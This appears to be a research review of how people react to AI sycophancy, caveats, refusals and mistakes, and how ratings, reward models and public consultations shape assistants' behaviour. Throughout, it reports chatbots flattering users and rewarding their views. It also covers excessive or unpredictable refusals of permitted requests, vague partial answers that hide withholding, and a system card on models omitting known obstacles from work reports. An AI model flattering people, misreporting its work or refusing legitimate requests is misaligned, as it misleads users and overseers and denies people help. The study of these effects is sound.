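*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. After one eight-turn conversation, those whose chatbot affirmed their actions were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

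They also thought better of the chatbot. In the two experiments where the researchers compared percentages, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. They also reported 6 to 9% more "moral trust" (belief in the system's integrity). Participants often called sycophantic models "objective," "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed their views.

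Moral trust is the rating in this experiment closest to a judgment of misbehavior, and flattery raised it. After one conversation, participants hadn't noticed a fault, so the higher rating doesn't mean they had come to forgive one.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference they found may reflect dislike of the chatbot that disapproved. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement. People in the three-week American trial also found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than a neutral one, which partly resolves the uncertainty.

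People can recognize sycophancy when asked to look for it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that participants rated highly sycophantic bots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, someone rating a highly sycophantic bot would give a higher score than someone rating a less sycophantic one about 95 times in 100.

Without such a prompt, people recognize sycophancy much less reliably. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people worked on problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. The researchers did not say whether the chatbots differed, and half the participants noticed no difference. One said the task had taken all their attention. None of those who noticed a difference said that sycophancy had led them astray.

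Learning that an assistant flatters its users can change how they feel about it. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people who realized that ChatGPT would validate any position found its feedback meaningless, and some lost confidence in work it had praised. Others valued the validation, and a few defended it with ideas from psychotherapy. Experience lowered the first group's opinion of the assistant, which fits the hypothesis that experience makes people more demanding. But that group had realized that the assistant would validate any position, which people may never learn from daily use alone.

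If people learned this from ordinary use, frequent users should be less impressed by sycophantic replies. Among the 391 people who discussed a problem with a chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues detected no difference in how frequent and infrequent AI users responded to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also found that none of the traits they tested, including AI use, significantly changed how much higher people rated sycophantic replies. These comparisons could miss a small difference, and someone who uses AI daily to fix spreadsheets may get little flattery. But they provide no evidence that the brother's two years of use would protect him as well as it does in the café example.

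People probably carry expectations from one assistant to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already used AI companions (programs designed for friendship or romance) and had them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants at first saw the new chatbot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it moved closer to their views of the companions.

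People may have been carrying over expectations they had formed elsewhere, or they may have a habitual way of seeing chatbots that returns once the novelty is gone. The study provides only indirect evidence of a change in what people expect assistants to do. None of these studies measured this directly by asking people how often they think an assistant will flatter them and checking whether the answer changes with use.

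### Confiding becomes more acceptable, the chatbot's conduct does not

The evidence for a change in how people think chatbots should behave comes from a team at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot started fresh each day. A second received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

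Before the first conversation and after the last, participants rated how comfortable they felt with four statements about what it is acceptable for people to do. Comfort with all four increased. The last column below divides each average change by the spread of individual changes, which can be worked out from the published standard errors:

| "It is acceptable for people to..." | Average change, in points | Change in standard deviations |
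|---|---|---|
| seek advice or recommendations from AI | +0.17 | 0.15 |
| seek emotional support and care from AI | +0.45 | 0.35 |
| have friendships with AI | +0.47 | 0.36 |
| share intimate information about themselves with AI | +0.74 | 0.53 |

These moderate shifts, after only about an hour and a half of conversation, are the closest any of these trials came to showing that familiarity changes what people accept. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation between experience with a use of AI and acceptance of it, and here the experience came before the shift in acceptance.

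But every group used a chatbot, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have risen without one. People sometimes answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question. Others may have wanted to justify what they had just done. Someone who has spent a week telling a chatbot about a painful friendship has a reason to call that acceptable. This explanation fits the largest increase well, but it fits the ratings of friendship with a chatbot less well, since the researchers had not asked anyone to befriend it. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the fifth, and they may have been the people who liked the chatbot least.

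The comparison between versions is better evidence about cause, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. After adjusting for their earlier answers, people whose chatbot remembered them ended up 0.22 points less accepting of seeking advice from AI than people whose chatbot started fresh. The difference was 0.15 for people whose chatbot had the survey profile. So acceptance depended partly on how the chatbot behaved, not only on exposure. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for running so many.

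All four statements concern what people may do with AI, not how an assistant should behave. The daily survey did include a question about behavior, "How appropriate was the behavior of the AI chatbot you interacted with?" The average answer did not change over the five days, but people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. If they had simply become more positive about everything, the appropriateness rating should have risen too.

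That is only mild evidence against the idea that familiarity makes conduct seem more proper, because the chatbot may have given people little to excuse. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed it escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent that before the main trial. They neither tried to make it flattering nor measured whether it was.

No trial seems to have tested whether weeks of flattery make flattery seem less wrong. The three-week American trial could have done so with a small addition. At the end, the researchers could have shown all four groups the same reply to the café plan, explained the problem with the rent, and asked how likely an assistant is to answer that way and how wrong it would be. The group without a chatbot would provide the unexposed comparison that the DeepMind trial lacks. If the sycophantic group judged the reply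 less wrong than the group without a chatbot did, familiarity would have made people more tolerant. If the group with the challenging chatbot judged it more harshly, that would support the rival view that experience makes people more demanding.

### A higher bar for other people

The baseline people learn from an assistant may also affect how they judge each other. At the end of the American trial, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who had used the neutral one, even though they spent about as much time with other people as before.

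Ibrahim and colleagues think the effect on satisfaction comes from people comparing how well the chatbot and other humans understand them. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The size of this gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, while feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself account for the effect. In a separate study with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them.

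This is some of the best experimental evidence that using an assistant can change people's standards. But the standard rose, and people applied it to their friends and families. By analogy, someone used to constant agreement might find a candid assistant disappointing, as some ChatGPT users did when GPT-5 arrived. People would then come to expect flattery without ever deciding that it is right. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication.

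Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose a broader version of this idea, which they call norm leakage. People give assistants curt orders and get polite, compliant answers whatever tone they use. Gu and colleagues suggest that these habits could carry over into how people speak to and judge each other, and that sycophantic assistants could strengthen them by rewarding rudeness with deference.

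The clearest support for the norm leakage hypothesis comes from experiments in which 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model. The researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. People who thought they had an AI partner made more demands of it and afterward judged an unrelated person's work 0.24 standard deviations more harshly. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence concerns effects measured soon after a brief interaction, and that some people might instead practice patience with an assistant. The hypothesis is also about how people treat each other, so even if it is right, we can't infer from it whether people excuse more in machines.

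### The assistants kept changing

Outside a trial, chatbots change as new models are released. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had another model, GPT-4.1, score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical model from 2025 behaved like the trial's Llama with the steering vector at a strength of 0.28, so models have been moving toward the 0.5 that people liked best.

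This drift fits the model of gradual change, but it may have a limit. People in the trial liked the warmest version less than the moderate one, so a company that kept adding warmth would eventually start losing approval, unless the amount of warmth people like rises with the amount they get. The trial didn't test that possibility, because it kept each person's version fixed. Researchers could test it by using steering vectors to make one group's chatbot warmer in twenty small steps and another group's in a single jump, then comparing how the two groups rate the same final version.

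Flattery may not have followed the same trend. Within a single model, the two rise together. When the researchers raised Llama's relationship-seeking from the lowest tested setting to the highest, its score on sycophancy tests climbed from 37% to 89%. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used a language model to rate replies for flattery and agreement, found no substantial trend toward more sycophancy across models over time. Companies could have made their models friendlier while training them to agree less, as OpenAI says it tried to do with GPT-5. Someone who used those models as they were released might have grown used to more warmth without encountering more flattery.

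ChatGPT's manner also became more human-like in real conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 people, who used their rights under European data protection law to download their ChatGPT histories. GPT-4o labeled the messages. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad," rose from about 30% to 60%. The share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT like a person, for example by saying "please," stayed between 20% and 30%.

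Participants did change how they used ChatGPT. The share who treated it as a companion at least once in a given month grew from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companion use still made up only about 9% of the average person's exchanges, and 43% of that use was role-playing games. The share of conversations in which someone followed at least one of the model's suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

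The growth in companion use may not mean that people grew comfortable with a machine that talks like a friend, because the logs record what they did and contain no ratings of what they expected or thought proper. Karnam and colleagues also recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT and gave up. And the growth began when GPT-4o arrived with better voice features. People treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges but only 14% of the rest, so some of them may have started chatting with it mainly because they could now do it out loud.

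## Hedges, refusals and mistakes: what users accept and what they resent

Someone can enjoy an assistant's flattery for weeks without noticing it, but a refusal is hard to miss because the user leaves without what they asked for. Caveats and mistakes fall in between, since a caveat is visible but easy to skip and a mistake stays hidden until something exposes it. Researchers have often measured how people react to these habits on a single occasion but have rarely asked the same people again weeks later, so we know more about what users dislike than about how their expectations are changing.

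### Hedging: people respond to doubt, at least at first

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely it was that language models' answers were right. Some participants read the models' ordinary explanations, and others read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were less confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more doubt.

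People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users never see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out useful information the models had about their own reliability. People's estimates were more accurate in the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

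Longer explanations also made people more confident, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that writes three careful paragraphs might therefore seem more reliable than one that writes "I am not sure".

Caveats seem to cost an assistant little in popularity. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two models and choose the better one or call a tie. A classifier sorted the replies into five kinds:

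| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Replies that answered the question but added an ethical disclaimer, for example by warning against gambling before giving a betting formula, did about as well with voters as ordinary replies. Replies that mentioned a technical limit, such as being unable to predict a football lineup with certainty, did somewhat worse. Voters may have preferred rival replies that sounded certain, or the models that mentioned a limit may have given weaker answers.

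Research on computer security suggests that people may stop reading caveats they see all the time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered at least partly between days, consistent with habituation. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps increasingly disregarded permission warnings, though less so when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

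An assistant's stock caveats, such as advice to consult a professional, resemble warning boxes that never change. But nobody seems to have tracked whether users read these caveats less after a few months. People may also respond differently to a sentence inside an answer than to a box that interrupts what they are doing.

People can also have a good reason to ignore caveats. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong. If an assistant adds a caveat to 90% of both its right and wrong answers, an answer with a caveat is still wrong 20% of the time, so the caveat is useless as a warning. If another assistant adds caveats to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 10 of the 80 right ones, an answer with a caveat is wrong 60% of the time. A user who reasonably learned to skip the first assistant's caveats will miss useful warnings if they keep skipping them with the second.

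Users of an assistant that hedges heavily will probably come to notice its caveats less, whether from habituation or from learning. No study seems to have measured whether they also come to think that so many caveats are proper.

### Refusals: unpopular, and more so when they moralize

In the Chatbot Arena votes, refusals did far worse than caveats. Ethical refusals beat ordinary answers only 4% of the time, compared with 13% for technical refusals. One possible reason is that an ethical refusal can imply that the user asked for something wrong, whereas a technical one is about the machine's limits. The requests may also explain part of the difference. If someone asks for today's gold price, a rival model without live data can't give a good answer either, so a refusal is less likely to lose the vote.

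Pasch found that voters penalized ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, for instance because it involved something illegal, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. A vote for the other model doesn't mean the voter thought the refusal was wrong.

Users seem to mostly encounter the kinds of refusal they like less. Of the refusals classified in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, and only 1% cited inability.

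People react better to softer refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people either a harmless or a harmful motive for each request and had them rate the replies. Some replies refused flatly, while others explained the refusal, suggested a related topic, or partially complied by giving general information without usable detail. Partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People still liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful.

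The best predictor of these ratings, including ratings of ethical appropriateness, was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations. We would expect this if expectations shape judgments of misbehavior. But participants rated the match just after reading the reply, so some who liked a reply may have decided that they had expected it.

Explanations may also lose their effect when people hear them often. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer,"* asked 599 Americans to rate up to 18 replies each, including any refusals. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When 4 were refusals, similar reasons raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may accept an excuse once or twice and then start to doubt it. This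 hints that repetition makes people less tolerant rather than more, but most participants finished in under 20 minutes, so the study can't tell us much about months of use.

### Do people get used to refusals?

The best evidence on refusals outside experiments comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who used the randomness in language models' replies. The same model may refuse one user's request and fulfill a nearly identical request from another. Comparing what the two users do next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect, provided nothing else important differs between them.

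Kireyev applied this method to logs from 15 models and checked whether each user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made people less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

For GPT-4, the cost was smaller with each release:

| GPT-4 release | Drop in users who continued after a refusal |
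|---|---|
| March 2023 | 17.4 points |
| November 2023 | 13.4 points |
| January 2024 | 9.8 points |

This pattern is consistent with people getting used to refusals, but it has other explanations. The dates are when OpenAI released the models, not when people used them, and the three groups were not the same users. The later models may also have refused more politely or turned down different requests.

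The penalty for refusing can depend heavily on the mix of users. A refusal from GPT-4o lowered its score by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample weighted toward risky requests.

Users who stay in the conversation don't necessarily accept the refusal either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. These users may have learned that a refusal isn't final. If more GPT-4 users learned this, fewer would leave after a refusal, however much they resented it.

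Researchers could get a clearer answer from the same data. Some of the logs identify repeat users by a scrambled internet address, so researchers should be able to check whether the tenth refusal a person receives drives them away less often than the first.

### No general fall in refusals

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on identical prompts about biological research and found refusal rates ranging from 0.6% to 94.9%, depending on the model. A researcher who switched between the models at the two extremes would have to relearn what to expect.

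Newer models don't always refuse less. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of 166 requests of the kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, and GPT-4o scored 17.67 while its successor GPT-5 scored 11.34. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (late 2026) left Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 out of its analysis because the model had refused so many of the questions. On one task, a choice between a gamble and a sure option, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Even a daily user would struggle to predict refusals like these.

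Some institutions now treat excessive refusal as a fault in itself. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues that models may be spreading restrictions on free expression when they refuse to help people criticize governments. The objection is based on the harm to speech, so it would apply however common such refusals became.

Ordinary users clearly dislike refusals, but it is harder to tell whether they have grown less tolerant of them, because none of these studies surveyed people in different years about how much refusing is too much.

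### Mistakes: lower expectations, and sometimes an exit

An assistant can avoid some mistakes by refusing to answer, but people seem to prefer the mistake. Nahar and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. Participants had some sense of which answers were false, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale. They rated the answers of an assistant that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of one that never did.

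But the participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing if an answer was false. Someone who had taken the wrong dose of a drug because of a false answer would probably wish the assistant had refused.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues studied how people react once they know about a mistake. They showed 162 people three scenes in which a chatbot suggested careers based on a woman's gender, cited an article that didn't exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants rated whether they would be angry and whether they would stop using the chatbot. The combined ratings for the three mistakes averaged between 3.3 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

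Many people responded to the invented article by expecting less. In about 20% of their comments, they accepted that AI makes mistakes. In another 20%, they said their future trust would depend on how the chatbot performed, and in 15% they mentioned plans to use it differently. They demanded better accuracy in fewer than 6%. These comments show a change in what people think a chatbot will do, but they don't show what people think it should do.

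People may stop using a chatbot after a mistake even if the mistake doesn't make them angry. One participant wrote, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake," but added that they probably wouldn't use it again.

These participants were imagining someone else's conversation. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks to see how people responded to real errors. They programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and it made others on its own. People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors by smiling, talking about what had gone wrong, leaning in for a better look or trying to help.

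Of the seven people who used the coffee robot more than once, three reacted when it got something right that it had previously got wrong, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". They were surprised because they had come to expect failure. But people still cared about the errors. When the robot failed repeatedly, they often stepped in to help, and some jeered at it or wandered off. Seven people are too few to support general conclusions, and a robot brewing coffee without a cup is a far more obvious error than a chatbot inventing a source.

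People who are attached to a chatbot may be more forgiving, at least for a while. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people in close, mostly romantic relationships with chatbots. One blamed the chatbot's unpredictable behavior on technological limits and resolved to be patient. Another learned which topics triggered the platform's restrictions and "just avoided those topics altogether". That person would no longer add to a count of refusals, even though the restrictions remained.

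Other users quit, including one woman who had created a shy, platonic friend on the Chinese app Xingye. She noticed the character becoming more and more flirtatious after the platform's policy changed. Under the drift model, users might not complain about a slow change like this. She may have noticed it because she had designed the character herself and so had a fixed idea of how it should behave. She stopped using the app and said the experience was like "suddenly losing a close friend".

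Nobody seems to have surveyed people year after year on how many invented facts they would tolerate from an assistant. Without that data, we can't tell whether the public has become more forgiving of mistakes or just less surprised by them.

### Does noticing a fault keep people from accepting it?

People may stay sensitive to faults that harm or inconvenience them right away, but get used to faults that are pleasant or hidden. This is an inference from these findings, because no study has followed the same people's reactions to flattery, caveats, refusals and mistakes over the same period.

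The ratings of refusals fit the pattern. Nearly three-quarters of participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues used AI tools at least a few times a week, yet they rated unexplained refusals close to the bottom of the scale. Any experience they had with refusals had not made them satisfied with an unexplained one. Flattery fits the pattern too, since people in earlier experiments often failed to notice it or took it for honesty.

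The popularity of partial compliance also fits. Zheng and colleagues defined it as giving a deliberately vague reply that seems cooperative, without saying that the assistant is refusing. People may have disliked it less because they got something useful, or because they didn't realize the assistant was holding anything back. If the second explanation is right, replacing flat refusals with vague answers could reduce complaints even if users got no more help, because they wouldn't notice that anything was being withheld.

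Other findings fit less well. Participants rated false answers as less accurate but still preferred them to refusals, so noticing a fault isn't enough to make people resent it most. Getting an answer at all may have mattered more to them. The weather study suggests that people can stop remarking on something unpleasant while it still makes them miserable, and the smaller drop-off after refusals in later GPT-4 releases might reflect the same thing. People can also stop paying attention to security warnings in plain view.

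Users may therefore stop objecting to a fault, even one they still notice, unless it keeps getting in their way. Refusals often do, unless users find a way around them, but caveats rarely do because people can skip them. Mistakes vary, since broken code stops work immediately, while an invented source might go unnoticed for years.

An experiment could separate the effect of noticing a fault from the effect of the kind of fault it is. Researchers would give two groups the same assistant, making the same mistakes, for a month, but point out the mistakes to only one group. They would then show both groups a new mistake, tell them it was one, and ask them to judge it. If repetition dulls people's reactions, the group that was told about the earlier mistakes should judge the new one more mildly than the other group. If people stay sensitive to mistakes they know about, that group should judge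 it at least as harshly.

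## How ratings and consultations enter company rules

Users who no longer object to an assistant's habit, or who never noticed it, still affect the data that companies collect. Companies train models on people's choices between answers and on ratings from live products, and they sometimes ask the public what the rules should be. They also compare each new model with the one before, which can carry a habit forward even without user feedback. Familiarity matters in the first three cases only if people's judgments reflect what they are used to and not just what they like, and there is little evidence that they do.

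### Training on people's choices

Companies often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will choose. They then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%. The formula also converts percentages into score differences, so if people choose A 59% of the time, A's score must be higher by ln(59/41), or about 0.36.

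Real data show a preference for agreeable answers of about that size. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three collections of human choices agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, a newer collection with annotators in five countries, the figure was 52.5%.

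Suppose two drafts of the café reply are equally useful, but one opens with praise, and people like praise as much as the HH-RLHF raters liked agreement. A company that always used the higher-scoring draft would pick the one with praise every time, although 41% of people would have chosen the draft without it.

Training usually doesn't go that far, because companies penalize the assistant for moving too far from the way it wrote before. The standard version multiplies the odds of praise by e^(score difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the table, the assistant starts out praising people in 30% of its replies. That figure and the penalties are invented.

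| Strength of penalty (β) | Replies with praise if 59% of people prefer it | Replies with praise if 52.5% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 54% |

With the weakest penalty, a 6.5-point difference in people's taste becomes a 40-point difference in the assistant's behavior. A strong penalty only slows this down. If the company trained five versions in a row with β at 1, each starting from the one before, praise would also reach 72%.

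The example assumes that raters chose an answer because it agreed with the user, which is doubtful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that agreeable answers often won when the user was right, so the agreeable answer was also the correct one. A reward model might still learn from such cases to score agreement highly in general. When agreeing was wrong, the collections of ratings conflicted. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena votes but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

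Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ELEPHANT* that preference data reward social sycophancy, their term for excessive protection of a user's self-image. Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Preferred answers were also more likely to be indirect, hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance (58% versus 54%). In 10,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset, the difference was only 1 percentage point for validation but 6 for indirectness. Training on these data may therefore teach a model to be indirect at least as much as to validate users' feelings.

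These results don't show that people choose agreement because they are used to it. The HH-RLHF raters already preferred agreement before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at a time when hardly anyone used an assistant daily. The smaller gap in Community Alignment might suggest that people have since tired of agreement, but that project used different prompts, annotators and instructions. A better test would be to give the old HH-RLHF pairs to people who use assistants daily and see whether they choose differently from the original raters.

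Preference training may not even be where most flattery comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. These are the average rates of social sycophancy, using Cheng and colleagues' test:

| Model | After training on general text | After learning from example answers | After preference training |
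|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the rise came when the models learned to imitate example answers. The researchers had to prompt the earliest versions differently, so the first column is less comparable. Across the three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

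OpenAI says that "humans or existing models" write its example answers. A new assistant could therefore pick up an old one's manner even without any user ratings. But the models that Yang and colleagues tested are much smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and their results don't rule out a larger effect when a company trains on ratings from its own users.

### Thumbs-up ratings and testers' doubts

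OpenAI trains its models using several scores combined, which reflect things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened the primary score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

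A small change in the weights can be enough to make a company reward flattery, even if neither its written rules nor its users' tastes have changed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary score takes 0.30 off a flattering reply and the user ratings add 0.35. If the primary score counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, flattery lowers the reply's total score by 0.17. If each counts for half, flattery raises it by 0.025.

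Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, and so did the ratings and usage figures from the small user trial. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several meant its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

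OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who have internalized its Model Spec, so they were judging the update partly against a written ideal, while the trial users were reacting to the replies they got. The testers came closer to the truth this time, but one case can't show how reliable their impressions are. OpenAI didn't say how often testers had also found something slightly off in updates that turned out well, and testers who found something off in every update would eventually be right about one.

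OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems with behavior, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. This gives users' ratings less weight. But OpenAI also said it might add an early testing phase for volunteers, who would probably be keener on AI than most users and have had more time to get used to it.

Ratings can also depend on when users give them. In its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time." People in the British trial found a relationship-seeking chatbot less engaging as the weeks passed, so a company that trains on ratings from the first few days may overestimate how much warmth people want.

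Users can also influence a product without rating anything. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said the router that chooses between models learned continuously from signals that included users switching models. Switching after a refusal provides such a signal, but users who have learned to rephrase the request instead don't provide it, even if the refusal annoys them just as much.

The April update is the best evidence that users' reactions can change how an assistant behaves, but it is poor evidence that the behavior they are already used to can have that effect. The trial users seem to have liked replies that were more flattering than usual, and their approval helped move the model away from the level of flattery they were used to.

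### Asking the public

A consultation gives people more time to think than a thumbs-up button does. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about how a model should behave, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the text of the Model Spec.

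OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness and on honesty, including when to express uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the Spec. The model may have agreed with the public because it had already learned what people like.

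To turn the disagreements into proposed rules, a researcher read people's rankings and explanations, and a model separately searched for changes that would increase agreement. When OpenAI reviewed the proposals, it also looked at risks that participants might not have considered, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it never showed participants the final wording. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content.

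This is the most direct path from public opinion to a company's rules, but we learn little from it about flattery, because the prompts covered contentious subjects, not how much praise is too much. We also can't tell whether experience with AI affected the rankings, because OpenAI recruited people with a range of AI use but did not report whether heavy and light users ranked answers differently.

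OpenAI has released the data, which could answer that question if they include each person's AI use alongside their rankings. One of the four answers to each prompt came from GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users knew at the time. If daily users ranked its answers higher than other people did, familiarity might be the reason, although people who like GPT-4o's style are also more likely to use it.

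No company seems to have published a newer consultation that makes this comparison. Community Alignment also drew on people in several countries, but it collects their choices between answers, not their views on what a company's rules should be. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in public consultation, and that the Spec had changed partly because it had learned more about "user preferences and needs". If experience with AI changes those preferences, later versions of the Spec could change too.

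### No worse than the last version

Companies usually report a new model's test results next to those of an earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. Its summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations". But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an assistant might hand over a finished-looking budget without mentioning that it could not open one of the files.

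The comparison was useful here because it showed one way the new models were worse. But a similar score is reassuring only if the earlier model was good enough. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned". He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the challenges to get harder, so he takes similar scores as a sign of "losing ground".

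A company can also miss drift because small differences look like chance. Suppose it gives every version 500 test prompts and counts the flattering replies. The first version flatters people in 10% of its replies, and each later one does so 3 points more often. The figures in brackets show how large a rise would have to be before the company could rule out chance by the usual 95% standard:

| Version | Flattering replies | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the first version |
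|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 3 points (4.0) | 3 points (4.0) |
| 3 | 16% | 3 points (4.4) | 6 points (4.2) |
| 4 | 19% | 3 points (4.7) | 9 points (4.3) |
| 5 | 22% | 3 points (5.0) | 12 points (4.5) |

If the company compares each version only with the previous one, it can truthfully report "no significant change" four times while flattery more than doubles. Comparing each version with the first would reveal the rise at version 3. Testing more prompts would also help because it lowers the numbers in brackets, but flattery could still rise undetected in smaller steps.

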